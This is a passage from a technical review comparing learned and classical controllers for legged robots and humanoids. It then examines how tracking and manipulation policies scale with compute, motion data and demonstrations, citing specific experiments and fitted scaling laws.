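Researchers at ETH Zurich ran some of the earliest careful comparisons. Hwangbo and colleagues compared their learned policy with the best existing controller for ANYmal. Dario Bellicoso, a member of the team, was first author on the paper that introduced the older controller, so the team probably knew how to run it properly.

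Both controllers received the same 30-second series of random speed commands, which changed every two seconds. The learned policy missed the commanded speed by 0.143 metres per second on average, and the classical controller by 0.231. The paper reports that the classical controller's error was about 95% higher, but these averages give a difference of 62%. The learned policy also used 30% less torque and 20% less mechanical power. It saved effort partly by walking with straighter knees, which would have made the classical controller fall much more often.

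With a separate policy trained for speed, ANYmal ran at 1.5 metres per second, up from its previous record of 1.2. Another policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine positions the researchers placed it in, including one almost upside down. Getting up is especially hard for the classical method described above because it involves many contacts that are difficult to schedule in advance.

Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, compared a learned policy with a classical controller outdoors. The policy used no cameras and relied on measurements of the robot's joints and body movements. It averaged 0.45 metres per second on moss and 0.34 in mud, compared with about 0.20 for the classical controller on both. It averaged 0.25 in thick vegetation, where the classical controller couldn't get through. These speeds understate the difference,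 because a person reset the classical controller after each fall and the averages excluded those failures.

The team then attached a 10-kilogram load, nearly a quarter of the robot's weight, which the simulated robots had never carried. The learned policy still climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimetres, while the classical controller couldn't climb any. The same policy drove two robots through four one-hour missions in a DARPA underground search contest without a failure. It had been trained only on rigid simulated ground, with no mud or snow.

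In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) added terrain sensing to a learned policy. ANYmal hiked a 2.2-kilometre mountain loop without a fall in 78 minutes, about the time a hiking planner suggests for people. It reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimetres, while the blind policy of Lee and colleagues began to struggle at 20 centimetres. Both policies were learned, so the comparison shows progress within learning, not an advantage over classical control. Much of the gain came from giving the policy new information about the shape of the ground ahead.

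These studies partly answer the question the races left open. The robot's body stayed the same while performance rose, so learning caused the improvement. But one group ran all three studies, often with few trials, and none measured how much a policy improves with ten times as much practice.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The most informative recent comparison is on Atlas. Sleiman and colleagues at Boston Dynamics and the RAI Institute tested a learned policy against Boston Dynamics' whole-body MPC in simulation. Both had to follow six reference motions from motion capture, video or animation. The table gives the average joint-angle error, converted to degrees.

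| Motion | Classical MPC | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 2.7° | 3.2° |
| Jog | 6.7° | 4.4° |
| Cartwheel | 13.6° | 5.0° |
| Turning over in a handstand | Failed | 8.4° |
| Roll on all fours | Failed | 4.9° |
| Dance | Failed | 5.5° |

MPC was slightly better at walking, where the contacts are easy to plan and the robot stays well within its limits. It did worse when the contacts were hard to plan, as in the dance. That motion came from a video in which the reconstructed feet slid across the floor, so the software's estimates of when they touched the ground were wrong. The team also left out crawls and forward rolls, because the MPC could handle contacts only at the hands and feet.

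The learned policy had an advantage in the test because it had trained on all six motions. An MPC controller can follow a new motion without training if the motion is physically possible and its contacts are correct. Sleiman and colleagues did not test their policy on unfamiliar motions, so it may have learned these six without gaining a general ability to follow others.

Learned movements also worked on the real Atlas, which crawled, cartwheeled and performed a short breakdance. Each skill had its own policy, which took about ten hours to train on one graphics processor.

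Results on the small humanoid BRUCE were more mixed. In *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025), a learned policy handled a wider range of surfaces than MPC, but its top speed was 28% below the 0.25 metres per second that MPC had reached in an earlier report. In *ECO* (2026), a policy trained under a limit on energy use consumed about a sixth as much energy as MPC at similar speeds. A policy trained in the ordinary way used 2.3 times as much energy as the one trained under the limit, so much of the saving came from the limit and not from learning alone.

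*MOBIUS* (2025) compared a classical controller with a learned policy on a two-legged robot that can also crawl, climb and roll. When the robot was standing still and received a sudden push, the classical controller failed at about 0.05 metres per second, while the learned policy stayed up at pushes of up to 0.25 metres per second. The difference is probably because the robot's asymmetric body is hard to describe accurately in equations. The learned policy followed forward speed commands slightly less well, but it drifted and turned less when it should have gone straight.

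A classical controller that fails after such a gentle push is a weak baseline. Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* reports that the company's four-legged robot Spot averaged hundreds of hours between falls under classical control. Much of the published evidence also comes from people who were developing learned policies and had less reason to spend months perfecting a classical controller. The ANYmal and Atlas comparisons deserve more weight because experienced teams built the classical controllers for their own robots.

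Speed comparisons also need care. The RAI Institute trained Spot to run at more than 5.2 metres per second, over three times the top speed of its standard controller. But Boston Dynamics designed the standard controller for customers who need the robot to stay upright during inspections and may not need it to run fast.

Classical control has improved too. In *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo*, Zhang, Howell and colleagues (2025) got a full-sized humanoid walking with a simple MPC method that uses a detailed model of the whole body. The method needed little adjustment between the simulator and the real robot, and operators could change the robot's behaviour while it moved. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists a version of MPC that chooses its own contacts, which let a four-legged robot trot and rear up without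 a fixed contact schedule. If that version becomes reliable on harder movements, it will remove one of the main handicaps of classical controllers.

### Hybrid controllers

Many engineers combine the two methods. *DTC* (Jenelten, He and colleagues, 2023) used a classical planner to choose footholds for the robot ANYmal and trained a policy to step on them. A robot learning by trial and error almost never crosses a row of stepping stones by moving at random, so it rarely earns a reward to learn from. Planned footholds allow it to earn a reward for each well-placed step.

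A purely learned policy failed to cross a 10-centimetre gap because it did not try to step over it. The hybrid crossed the same gap in all ten attempts, and then crossed four 60-centimetre gaps in all four attempts. When the researchers hid a gap from the robot's sensors, two classical controllers failed consistently over five attempts each. The hybrid recovered because its policy had learned to disregard the plan when it sensed that the ground was not as expected.

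Jenelten and colleagues could also swap in a better planner without retraining the policy, which had taken two weeks to train on more than 4,000 simulated robots. With the original planner, the robot could reliably get over obstacles of about 40 centimetres. Classical engineering raised this to 48 centimetres, with a planner that took account of the knees.

Other hybrids use the planner only during training. *Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2026) ran MPC inside the simulator to guide a humanoid's training, which took less than six hours. The trained policy followed speed commands better than one trained without MPC, even at speeds outside its training range, and recovered better from pushes in every direction tested. Running MPC more often during training brought diminishing returns.

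A learned component can also assist MPC while the robot moves. *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) used this approach on robots weighing 50 to 120 kilograms. The robots developed irregular stepping patterns instead of following a fixed gait. The controller transferred to real robots without physics randomisation, though the tests covered only flat ground.

Spot's commercial software also combines learned and classical control. Its classical version compared dozens of MPC plans in less than a millisecond and used the one with the highest score. This used a lot of onboard computing, and changing the scoring rule to fix one problem risked causing another. In 2024 Boston Dynamics started using a learned policy for the hardest part of the strategy and kept a single MPC controller for what it already did well. The company trained the policy in more than a million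 simulations, then tested it on a fleet of robots that together ran for over 2,000 hours a week.

Boston Dynamics reports that Spot now falls less often, especially on slick or irregular surfaces, but gives no figure for the reduction. It also acknowledges that the hybrid largely has the same limits as its classical model, and has been testing other designs for that reason.

### What classical engineering does better

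Classical methods offer some guarantees. The simplified MPC problem for Mini-Cheetah has a single best solution, and the solver can always find it. Its plans will respect the friction limits the engineer set. The robot can still fall if the real floor is more slippery than the engineer assumed, but engineers at least know which assumptions have to hold.

Failures are also easier to diagnose in classical systems. When a robot slips, an engineer can compare the planned forces with the measured ones, and may find that the friction setting was too high. A neural network has no single number for friction that an engineer can check. Boston Dynamics describes its classical systems as "debuggable". When a robot falls under the learned policy, the company recreates the fall in simulation and adds it to the training or test set. This can work well, but only for falls that the simulator can reproduce.

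Classical controllers need little data, mainly the robot's dimensions, masses and motor limits. This is a small advantage for walking, because learned controllers can be trained in simulation, and Hwangbo and colleagues needed only minutes of real recordings. The advantage is much larger for manipulation, where learned controllers depend on recordings of people.

Hwangbo and colleagues estimate that engineers typically spend months developing a classical controller for each new manoeuvre. With learned controllers, they tuned the reward for walking in about two days and the one for getting up in about a week. Somebody still has to build the simulator and decide what to reward, but with learning, the second and third skills can take much less work than the first.

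### Where learning has won

Learned controllers have largely replaced classical ones in locomotion. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reported in 2026 that nearly every company making a humanoid teaches it to walk with reinforcement learning in simulation. The head-to-head tests support that choice for rough ground, recovery from falls and movements with many contacts. Planning is still useful where safe footholds are rare, because hybrids that combine it with learning have beaten purely learned policies there. Many of the successful policies needed only hours of training on one computer, so the method, the simulator and the sensors may have mattered as much as the amount of compute.

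None of these tests involves handling objects, so they can't show that learning outperforms classical engineering at manipulation. Reinforcement learning in simulation, which works for walking, has two problems there. The first is that a robot acting at random may never succeed and so never earn a reward. Understanding AI gives the example of a simulated hand learning to hammer a nail. When researchers tried this in 2017, training failed when they rewarded only success. With extra rewards for intermediate steps, training took 50 hours and produced an awkward grip. With 25 human demonstrations, it took about six hours and produced better technique. The second problem is that simulators reproduce contact and friction imperfectly, so a grip that works in simulation may slip in reality.

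Classical control can help produce the demonstrations that manipulation policies need. Boston Dynamics trained a policy that controls the whole of Atlas from camera images and written instructions. To record the training demonstrations, people in virtual-reality headsets steered the robot while its model predictive controller (MPC) kept it balanced and moving smoothly. The trained policy does the task on its own.

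Learned controllers have not displaced classical engineering in industrial automation. A conventional factory arm can repeat a programmed path to within about a tenth of a millimetre, thousands of times a day, with the parts arriving in the same place each time. An engineer can check that path once and leave it alone. A factory would have no reason to switch to a learned policy until it matched that precision and reliability, and the policy's ability to adapt would add little. A learned policy makes more sense where parts vary, arrive in a jumble or change every few weeks, because reprogramming then becomes a large part of the cost.

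Boston Dynamics intends Atlas for that kind of work. In October 2025, a research version sorted roof racks for the assembly line at a Hyundai factory in Georgia, according to The Decoder's *Boston Dynamics unveils production Atlas designed for warehouses and factory floors*. The company says in *Atlas evolution from research robot to industrial humanoid* that the robot can take on new tasks in less than a day. Neither account includes a success rate or a comparison with a conventional machine doing the same job, both of which a factory manager would need.

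## Whether whole-body control of humanoids scales with data and compute

The tests in which learned controllers outperformed classical ones compared finished policies, so they didn't measure how much a policy improves with ten times the training. Since late 2025, several groups have measured this for humanoids, almost always with motion tracking as the training task. More compute has usually lowered the error, and one group has fitted a formula to the decline. More recordings of human movement have helped much less, except when they added new kinds of movement.

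### Motion tracking as a training task

In motion tracking, a simulated humanoid tries to reproduce recorded human movements. The recordings come from motion-capture studios or from software that estimates people's poses in ordinary video. Engineers adapt each one to the robot's proportions and joint limits, and discard movements the robot can't perform, such as sitting on a chair that the simulation doesn't include. About 50 times a second, the policy receives the pose the robot should be in and the robot's sensor readings, and outputs target positions for the joints. Engineers train the policy by reinforcement learning, in the same kind of simulation they use for walking.

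Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report*, describe a typical reward. Its term for body position is

r = exp(−d²/0.3²)

Here d² is the average squared distance, in square metres, between parts of the robot's body and their positions in the recording. The term equals 1 when every part is in place and 0.37 when every part is 30 centimetres off. Similar terms reward the right rotations and speeds, and penalties discourage jerky actions. The simulator ends the attempt if the pelvis strays more than 25 centimetres from its recorded position.

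Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *SONIC* that motion tracking scales because the same reward works for any recorded movement, whereas a reward for walking forward is little help in learning to dance or get up off the floor. Every frame of every recording supplies a target pose, so the training signal stays informative as the collection grows.

Researchers usually report position error, the average distance between key points on the robot's body and their targets over a whole movement. They often use 14 points, from the pelvis out to the hands and feet. Most measure positions relative to the robot's pelvis or torso, so a robot that performs a dance perfectly while drifting across the room still gets a low error. Global error also counts the drift. Both errors are measured by running the policy, so unlike the prediction error in imitation learning, they include mistakes that build up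 as the robot moves.

### Recordings supply variety and simulation supplies quantity

"Data" in this work can mean either recordings of movements or the simulated experience a policy learns from. A ten-second recording of a kick only sets a goal. The policy learns by trying to reach that goal in simulation, as many times as the compute allows. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gathers a batch of attempts, uses them to adjust the policy, then discards them and gathers more. In *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish the quantity of simulated experience, which depends on how many robots the simulator runs and for how long, from its diversity, which depends on the recordings.

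They tested the two separately. To increase quantity, they used more graphics processors and let each simulated robot take more steps between updates. The largest setting, with 64 processors and 64 steps, gave the best results in nearly every test, though raising only one of these numbers didn't always help.

To test diversity, the researchers trained policies on five nested collections of recordings. The smallest three held a third, two thirds and all of the training part of one dataset, and the largest two added recordings from other sources. They grouped similar movements into clusters and counted how many clusters each collection covered. Going from a third of the original training data to all of it left coverage at about 94% and improved the policies only marginally. Adding the other sources raised coverage to 98% and then almost 100%. This made a substantial difference on test movements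 from new sources, but little on test movements like those in the original dataset.

Hours of recording are therefore a poor measure of how useful motion data is. A thousand more hours of people walking would do little to improve a robot's cartwheel, and a scaling law fitted to one kind of recording may not hold when developers add another.

Video is an easy way to add variety because people have already filmed a wide range of activities. But reconstructing movement from video introduces errors, some of which depend on the camera angle. Chen and colleagues used video as their main source of variety and mixed in cleaner studio recordings. Their policy had about 40% less global error than the best earlier policy they tested. They also changed the network and the training method, so the video may account for only part of the gain.

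### Why reward itself need not follow a power law

Reward often doesn't rise as smoothly as prediction error falls. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) gives the example of the video game StarPilot, where the learning curve is uneven because players get one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for finishing the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some ability to aim and dodge, but a player who has that ability needs little more skill to average 15 or 20.

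The reward for motion tracking is also a distorted measure of accuracy. Halving the distance to the target from 5 centimetres to 2.5 raises the position term only from 0.973 to 0.993, so a plot of reward would look almost flat while the robot became twice as accurate.

Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with *intrinsic performance*, defined as the least compute with which any model in the same family could reach that score. Across several games and a digit-labelling task, it approximately followed this law:

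I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters in the network, E is the number of interactions with the game, and the rest are fitted constants. The law helps researchers decide how to divide compute between a larger network and more interactions. It can't forecast the score, because intrinsic performance is in units of compute.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, had more success by rating policies the way chess players are rated. One policy beat another if it scored higher on the same level of a game. The best ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. In two games, a fit to small runs overestimated results at ten times the compute by the equivalent of about 6 percentage points of win rate, and at a hundred times the compute by about 11 points. Extrapolating the average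 score was much less accurate.

Even the ratings were somewhat irregular. In one game, a smaller network overtook a larger one for part of the range, apparently because policies were switching from fighting to a more rewarding skill. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single law fits all reinforcement learning. Ratings also have no physical units, so an engineer can't use them to predict how far a robot's hand will be from its target. Tracking error in millimetres avoids that problem, but it may not follow a power law either.

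### SONIC and other large tracking policies

Luo and colleagues at NVIDIA trained SONIC, a tracking policy for the Unitree G1, a 1.3-metre humanoid with 29 joints. They started with about 700 hours of motion capture and kept 611 after removing movements the robot can't perform. The largest run occupied 128 graphics processors for seven days, or about 21,000 GPU-hours. (One GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.)

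Separate experiments on a humanoid controller varied network size, motion data and compute, and the success rate rose in all three. An attempt counted as a success if the robot's pelvis, hands and feet all stayed within 25 centimetres of the right height. Enlarging the network from 1.2 million to 42 million parameters raised the success rate from 98.0% to 99.6%, which reduced failures by 80%, from one in 50 attempts to one in 250. The average position error on kinds of movement absent from training fell by only 14%, from 27.7 to 23.8 millimetres.

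These results don't establish a scaling law. Luo and colleagues drew curves without fitting a formula to them. They also changed one resource at a time, so the curves can't show whether extra recordings become more useful with extra compute. Every run in the compute experiment made 50,000 updates, and the larger runs used more processors to gather a bigger batch of experience for each update. The experiment therefore didn't test the effect of training for longer. The spread around each curve comes from six evaluations of each setup, and may understate how much results would vary if the team repeated the training.

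The training task seems to affect how much compute a controller can benefit from. OpenHomie, a specialised walking controller, stopped improving beyond eight processors, while SONIC kept improving. When both followed speed commands of up to 5 metres per second in simulation, SONIC stayed upright in 197 of 200 runs and OpenHomie in 86.

Zeng and colleagues have since beaten SONIC with a network of only 3 million parameters. On movements from new sources, their policy had a local error of 40 millimetres, compared with 43 for SONIC, and a global error of 92 millimetres, compared with 504. Nearly all of the global improvement came from giving the policy its position in the room. Without that information, its global error rose to 473 millimetres, and its success rate fell from 98% to 26% because this test counts drifting away as a failure. The global comparison puts SONIC at a disadvantage because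 it isn't designed to follow a path across the floor.

The type of network also matters. Zeng and colleagues found that a medium-sized Transformer, the kind of network behind language models, matched or outperformed a much larger network of the simpler kind used in SONIC. Enlarging the Transformer further helped less and less, and in some control modes the gains stopped early.

*Humanoid-GPT* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest motion dataset in these studies, with 2 billion frames, including speeded-up and slowed-down copies that made it about five times larger. The team trained hundreds of specialist policies by reinforcement learning, then trained one Transformer to imitate them. With a small network, going from 2 million to 20 million frames cut the average position error by 26%, from 62.7 to 46.5 millimetres. With a medium-sized network, going from 200 million to 2 billion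 frames cut it by 7%, from 44.8 to 41.5 millimetres. Fitting a power law to each pair of points gives an exponent of 0.13 for the small network and 0.03 for the medium-sized one.

### The QTOP law for compute and motion data

In *QTOP*, Peschl, Kianfar and Dijkman (2026) varied compute and motion data together and fitted a formula to the results. QTOP is their modified version of PPO. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect, and reinforces actions that turn out better than expected. These estimates are hard to learn across thousands of different movements, and a poor estimate for one movement can distort the whole update. QTOP's critic predicts a range of likely rewards instead of one number, and half of the training signal depends on where the actual reward falls within that range. A reward higher than 90% of those predicted then counts about equally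 for a slow walk and a spinning kick.

For the scaling law, the team trained QTOP on 4, 12 and 24 hours of motion, three times for each amount, and measured the error at intervals as training went on. The network had 11.5 million parameters throughout. They fitted this formula:

E(C, D) = E₀ + A·D^γ·C^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

E is the average position error relative to the robot's torso, C is compute in GPU-hours, and D is hours of motion. E₀ is the error floor, and A and B set the size of the other two terms. The fitted exponents are α = 0.592, β = 0.0277 and γ = 0.0915. The formula accounts for 98% of the variation in the measured errors.

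The term containing A is the error due to insufficient training. It shrinks with compute but grows with the amount of motion, because a policy with more movements to learn needs more practice. The term containing B is the error due to having too few recordings. Doubling each resource has the following effects:

| Change | Training term, A·D^γ·C^(−α) | Data term, B·D^(−β) |
|---|---|---|
| Double the compute | Falls by 34% | No change |
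| Double the motion | Rises by 6.5% | Falls by 1.9% |

Halving the training term takes 3.2 times as much compute, but halving the data term would take more than 70 billion times as much motion data, so the data term is almost constant in practice. Doubling the motion data requires extra practice, but 11% more compute is enough to make up for it.

The exponent of 0.592 applies only to the training term, so it overstates how much compute reduces the total error. With about 25 hours of motion, raising compute from 13.7 to 1,303 GPU-hours cut the total error from 55 to 35 millimetres. Under the law, that 95-fold increase shrinks the training term to about a fifteenth. Together, these figures imply that the training term fell from about 21 millimetres to 1.5. The remaining error of about 34 millimetres comes from the floor and the data term, so even unlimited compute would lower the total by only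 another millimetre or two.

A power law with no floor, drawn through the same two points, has an exponent of 0.1. It predicts an error of 28 millimetres after another tenfold increase in compute, whereas the QTOP law predicts about 34. A developer deciding whether to pay for that run would need to know which forecast is right.

The error floor probably depends on the network and the method. SONIC reached an error of about 24 millimetres with a larger network, more motion data and more compute, although on different test movements. Better algorithms also help. After 200 GPU-hours, QTOP's error on one set of unfamiliar movements was 38 millimetres, compared with 42 for standard PPO. On the fitted curve, QTOP reaches 42 millimetres after about 65 GPU-hours, roughly a third of the compute PPO used.

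Peschl and colleagues conclude that up to about 700 GPU-hours, doubling compute helps more than doubling the motion data. Beyond that, according to the scaling law, doubling the data helps more, but either doubling would lower the error by less than a millimetre.

### How far the law can forecast

The team tested the law by fitting it to 12 measurements from two of the dataset sizes and using it to predict six measurements from the third. The predictions missed by 0.9 millimetres on average, which is small compared with the 20 millimetres by which the error fell during training. But at the largest compute budget, the amount of motion data changed the error by only two or three millimetres, so a forecast that ignored dataset size might have done nearly as well.

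The test also covered the same range of compute as the fit, whereas OpenAI forecast GPT-4's error from much smaller training runs. Peschl and colleagues showed that their curve can predict held-back points within that range, but not that it can predict the result of a much larger training run.

The law also seems to understate the value of motion data at the top of its range. At 1,303 GPU-hours, five times as much motion data lowered the measured error by nearly 8%. With β = 0.0277, the formula gives a reduction of at most 4.4%, unless the error floor is negative, which makes no physical sense. The data term changes by only about 5% over the measured range, so it is hard to separate from the floor in any fit.

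To compare their results with SONIC's, Peschl and colleagues divided each total reduction in error by the number of doublings:

| Policy | Resource | Range | Error reduction per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| QTOP | Compute | 13.7 to 1,303 GPU-hours | 5.59% |
| QTOP | Motion | 5 to 25 hours | 3.31% |
| SONIC | Compute | 2,000 to 21,000 GPU-hours | 3.10% |
| SONIC | Motion | 22 to 556 hours | 0.53% |

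Increasing SONIC's motion data 25-fold lowered its error by only about 2.5%. Luo and colleagues made their smaller datasets by sampling evenly across the types of movement in one collection, so the larger ones mostly added more examples of the same types. Zeng and colleagues found that this kind of increase helps least. SONIC's result may therefore be weak evidence about the value of adding new kinds of movement.

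The comparison is rough because the two teams used different error measures and test movements. Peschl and colleagues caution that their law covers only 4 to 24 hours of motion and about 1,300 GPU-hours, roughly a tenth of the compute used to train the largest tracking policies. They don't know whether it holds at larger scales, and suggest that motion data may matter more once policies are trained with enough compute to benefit from it.

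### What lower tracking error buys on a real robot

Peschl and colleagues also ran QTOP and standard PPO on a real Unitree G1. Both policies had trained on 24 hours of motion for about 1,000 GPU-hours. With each policy, the robot performed 32 movements three times. The movements included several styles of walking, restocking a shelf, cleaning a whiteboard and playing pool. QTOP's position error was about 8% lower than PPO's, similar to its advantage in simulation.

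The difference was easiest to see in martial arts. Under PPO, the robot took extra steps to keep its balance and drifted away from its starting position, while under QTOP it followed the recording more closely. The difference was subtler in the whiteboard task. The team reports that QTOP can position the hands and feet significantly better, but they don't give a success rate for cleaning the board. Both policies used the same amount of compute, so the trials show that gains from a better algorithm can carry over from simulation to a robot, but they don't test whether gains from a bigger training run do.

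Qi and colleagues came closer to testing scale on a real robot by having a G1 perform four unfamiliar dances with small and medium-sized versions of Humanoid-GPT. The medium-sized network had lower joint-angle error in three of the dances, and its average error was 4% lower (5.4 degrees instead of 5.6).

SONIC completed 123 of 124 movements on a real G1. Its average error was 25.7 millimetres, compared with 22.3 in simulation. The error at the feet was larger, at 53.7 millimetres on the robot and 29.0 in simulation. That 24.7-millimetre gap is several times larger than the few millimetres SONIC gained from more compute, so simulating foot contact with the ground more accurately might reduce the real robot's foot error more than a longer training run.

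A few millimetres of local error hardly matter in a dance but could matter when a robot reaches for a door handle, which also requires its hand to be in the right place in the room. In simulation, QTOP's hands and feet were on average 37 centimetres from their global targets on one test set and 45 centimetres on the other, because the policy has no measurement of where the robot is. A robot that has to grasp something would need cameras or another way to correct the drift.

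### What tracking leaves out

A tracking policy needs a person or another model to choose the movement. Models that turn instructions into movements also seem to improve with scale. In *Unveiling the Impact of Data and Model Scaling on High-Level Control*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one to produce robot movements from written descriptions, and used a separate tracking policy to carry them out. An automatic evaluator ranked descriptions by how well they matched each generated movement. The right description was in the top three 71% of the time when the model had trained on a fifth of the data, and 81% when it had trained on all of it, about 260 hours.

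*Movens-Zero* (Bu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used more than 10,000 hours of movement reconstructed from internet videos. On a similar measure with a different test set, its model scored 12.7% with 1% of the data and 62.6% with all of it. Enlarging the part of the network that generates movements from 64 million to 911 million parameters raised the score from 10.3% to the same 62.6%. Fully filtering and correcting the data also raised the score by 14 percentage points with the same number of examples.

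These scores measure whether a movement fits an instruction, so a generated movement could match "pick up the cup" perfectly with no cup in the room. The tracking reward has the same limitation. It depends only on the robot's body, so a policy that copies someone lifting a box gets the same reward whether or not it actually lifts a box.

Luo and colleagues connected SONIC to a vision-language-action model so that the robot could handle objects, and trained that model on recordings of people teleoperating the robot. After training on 300 recordings, the robot walked to a table and put an apple on a plate in 18 of 20 attempts. It succeeded in six of ten attempts at a harder task, which was to pick up a soda can, carry it to a bin, open the lid with a foot pedal and throw the can in. The average success rate over five tasks was 75%.

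SONIC had followed more than 99% of the recorded movements on the real robot, so most of these failures probably came from choosing the wrong movement or from contact with the objects. Success with the soda can fell from 60% to zero when the vision-language-action model output ordinary body poses instead of SONIC's compact codes for movements.

Luo and colleagues didn't repeat these tasks with smaller or less-trained versions of SONIC, so it's unknown whether reducing the tracking error from 27 to 24 millimetres helps the robot put more apples on plates. More simulated practice could improve the tracking, but the model that chose the movements depended on demonstrations that people had to record on a robot.

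## How success at a single manipulation task grows with demonstrations

People record manipulation demonstrations one at a time, so developers would like to know in advance how many a task needs. Several studies have measured this for single tasks, such as pouring a drink or inserting a peg. Success usually rises with the number of demonstrations, sometimes regularly enough to fit a power law, but the exponent depends on how much the demonstrations differ from one another and how precise the robot has to be.

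### Testing a robot arm in new places

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is based on more than 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials on a real robot arm. People recorded the demonstrations with a handheld gripper fitted with a camera, without using a robot. Each policy learned only one task.

Most of the work concerned two tasks. In one, the arm picked up a drink bottle, tipped it over a mug and set it down on a red coaster. The cap stayed on during tests, so no water flowed. In the other, the arm picked up a computer mouse and placed it facing forwards on a mouse pad. If the mouse lay at an angle, the arm had to push it straight first.

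For each task, the team collected three sets of demonstrations: 32 objects in one place, one object in 32 places, and 32 places that each had their own object. They recorded about 120 demonstrations for each object, place or pair. Then they trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 objects, places or pairs and tested each policy only on objects or places missing from its training data.

Testers gave up to three points for each step of the task, and the team divided the total by the maximum, so a perfect attempt scores 1. At each starting position, the testers ran all the policies in random order without knowing which was which. Lin and colleagues then fitted this formula:

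1 − S = β·X^(−α)

S is the average score, so 1 − S is the shortfall from perfection. X is the number of training objects, places or pairs, and β is the fitted shortfall when X is 1. Fitting the formula to the published scores gives these exponents:

| What varied in training | Pouring | Placing a mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Places | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Places and objects together | 0.58 | 0.68 |

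At an exponent of 0.70, it takes 2.7 times as many objects to halve the shortfall. That is fast compared with language models, though a robot's task score and a language model's error on text are different quantities. The two tasks have similar exponents for objects but different ones for places. Halving the shortfall took 2.3 times as many places for pouring and 4.4 times as many for the mouse task.

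A higher exponent can accompany a lower score when there are few training places or objects. For pouring, the exponent was higher for places than for objects, but training in eight places gave a score of 0.69, while training with eight objects gave 0.81.

The team used scores because prediction error did not reliably track them. When places and objects varied together in the pouring task, prediction error fell steadily as the score rose. But when only the objects varied, prediction error went up with 16 training objects even though the robot did better. In another comparison, a policy with 18% lower prediction error than another scored 0.72 on the robot, while the other scored 0.90.

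### Why variety helps more than repetition

The table uses Lin and colleagues' published scores to compare policies that each trained on roughly 450 demonstrations, but with different numbers of places and objects.

| Place-object pairs | Demonstrations per pair | Score for pouring | Score for placing a mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 112 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | about 56 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | about 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
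| 32 | about 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Spreading the same number of demonstrations over eight times as many pairs of places and objects more than doubled the score for placing a mouse. Adding more demonstrations for the same pairs helped much less. In a separate test with 16 places and 64 objects, performance levelled off at about 800 demonstrations. Between 800 and 6,400 demonstrations, the score for pouring went from 0.78 to 0.73 and the score for the mouse from 0.66 to 0.63.

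With one object per place, performance levelled off at 50 demonstrations per object-place pair, or 400 for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32.

Sampling in a survey works in a similar way. Suppose a researcher estimates the average height of a country's ten-year-olds by visiting M schools and measuring K children in each. The variance of the estimate is

A/M + B/(M·K)

where A is the variance between schools and B the variance between children in the same school. Measuring more children per school shrinks only the second term. Once K is well above B/A, further measurements barely help, and that threshold is the same for 8 schools as for 32. A neural network does not compute an average, so the analogy is loose, but it would explain why the limit of 50 stayed the same as the number of pairs grew.

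A policy can also pick up accidental cues. If every demonstration takes place on a white table, the policy may learn to reach for whatever is dark. Another hundred demonstrations on the white table would not correct this, but a few on a dark table might.

Lin and colleagues recommend visiting as many places as possible and using one object in each. Adding objects helped when there were only a few places, but made a negligible difference with 16. *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that setting up a new scene takes much longer than repeating a task in the same one, and proposes varying the camera's viewpoint as a quicker substitute. Varying the viewpoint may be a good choice, because *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which reviews the evidence on training data, reports that backgrounds stop being an obstacle once the data cover them well, while changes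 in camera position remain the hardest to handle.

Greater variety in the training data sometimes raises success more slowly than it did for Lin and colleagues. In *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026), increasing the number of training objects from 10 to 100 raised success on unfamiliar objects from 27% to 42%. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.10, compared with 0.70 for the bottles and mice. Varying rooms and objects together helped more than varying either alone.

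### Ninety per cent success, and a forecast for 99%

Lin and colleagues tested their recipe on two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people spent one afternoon collecting 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each. The table shows the success rates for all four tasks in eight new places with unfamiliar objects.

| Task | Success rate | Worst of the eight places |
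|---|---|---|
| Pouring | 85% | 40% |
| Placing a mouse | 92.5% | 80% |
| Folding a towel | 87.5% | 60% |
| Unplugging a charger | 90% | 60% |

Each success rate comes from 40 attempts, so a measured 90% is compatible with a true rate from about 77% to 96%. Still, this is strong evidence that an afternoon's work can teach a robot a simple task well enough to attempt it almost anywhere. The towels were already folded several times and needed only one more fold, and the team avoided drawers because large moving objects interfere with the gripper's position tracking.

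Each policy used a vision network that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of images, so the demonstrations were not its only training data. When the team started with an untrained vision network of the same size, the score for pouring fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Enlarging the pretrained vision network raised the score from 0.66 to 0.81 and then to 0.90, while enlarging the part of the policy that generates actions did not help. The data exponents therefore describe how much demonstrations help a policy that already has a good pretrained vision network.

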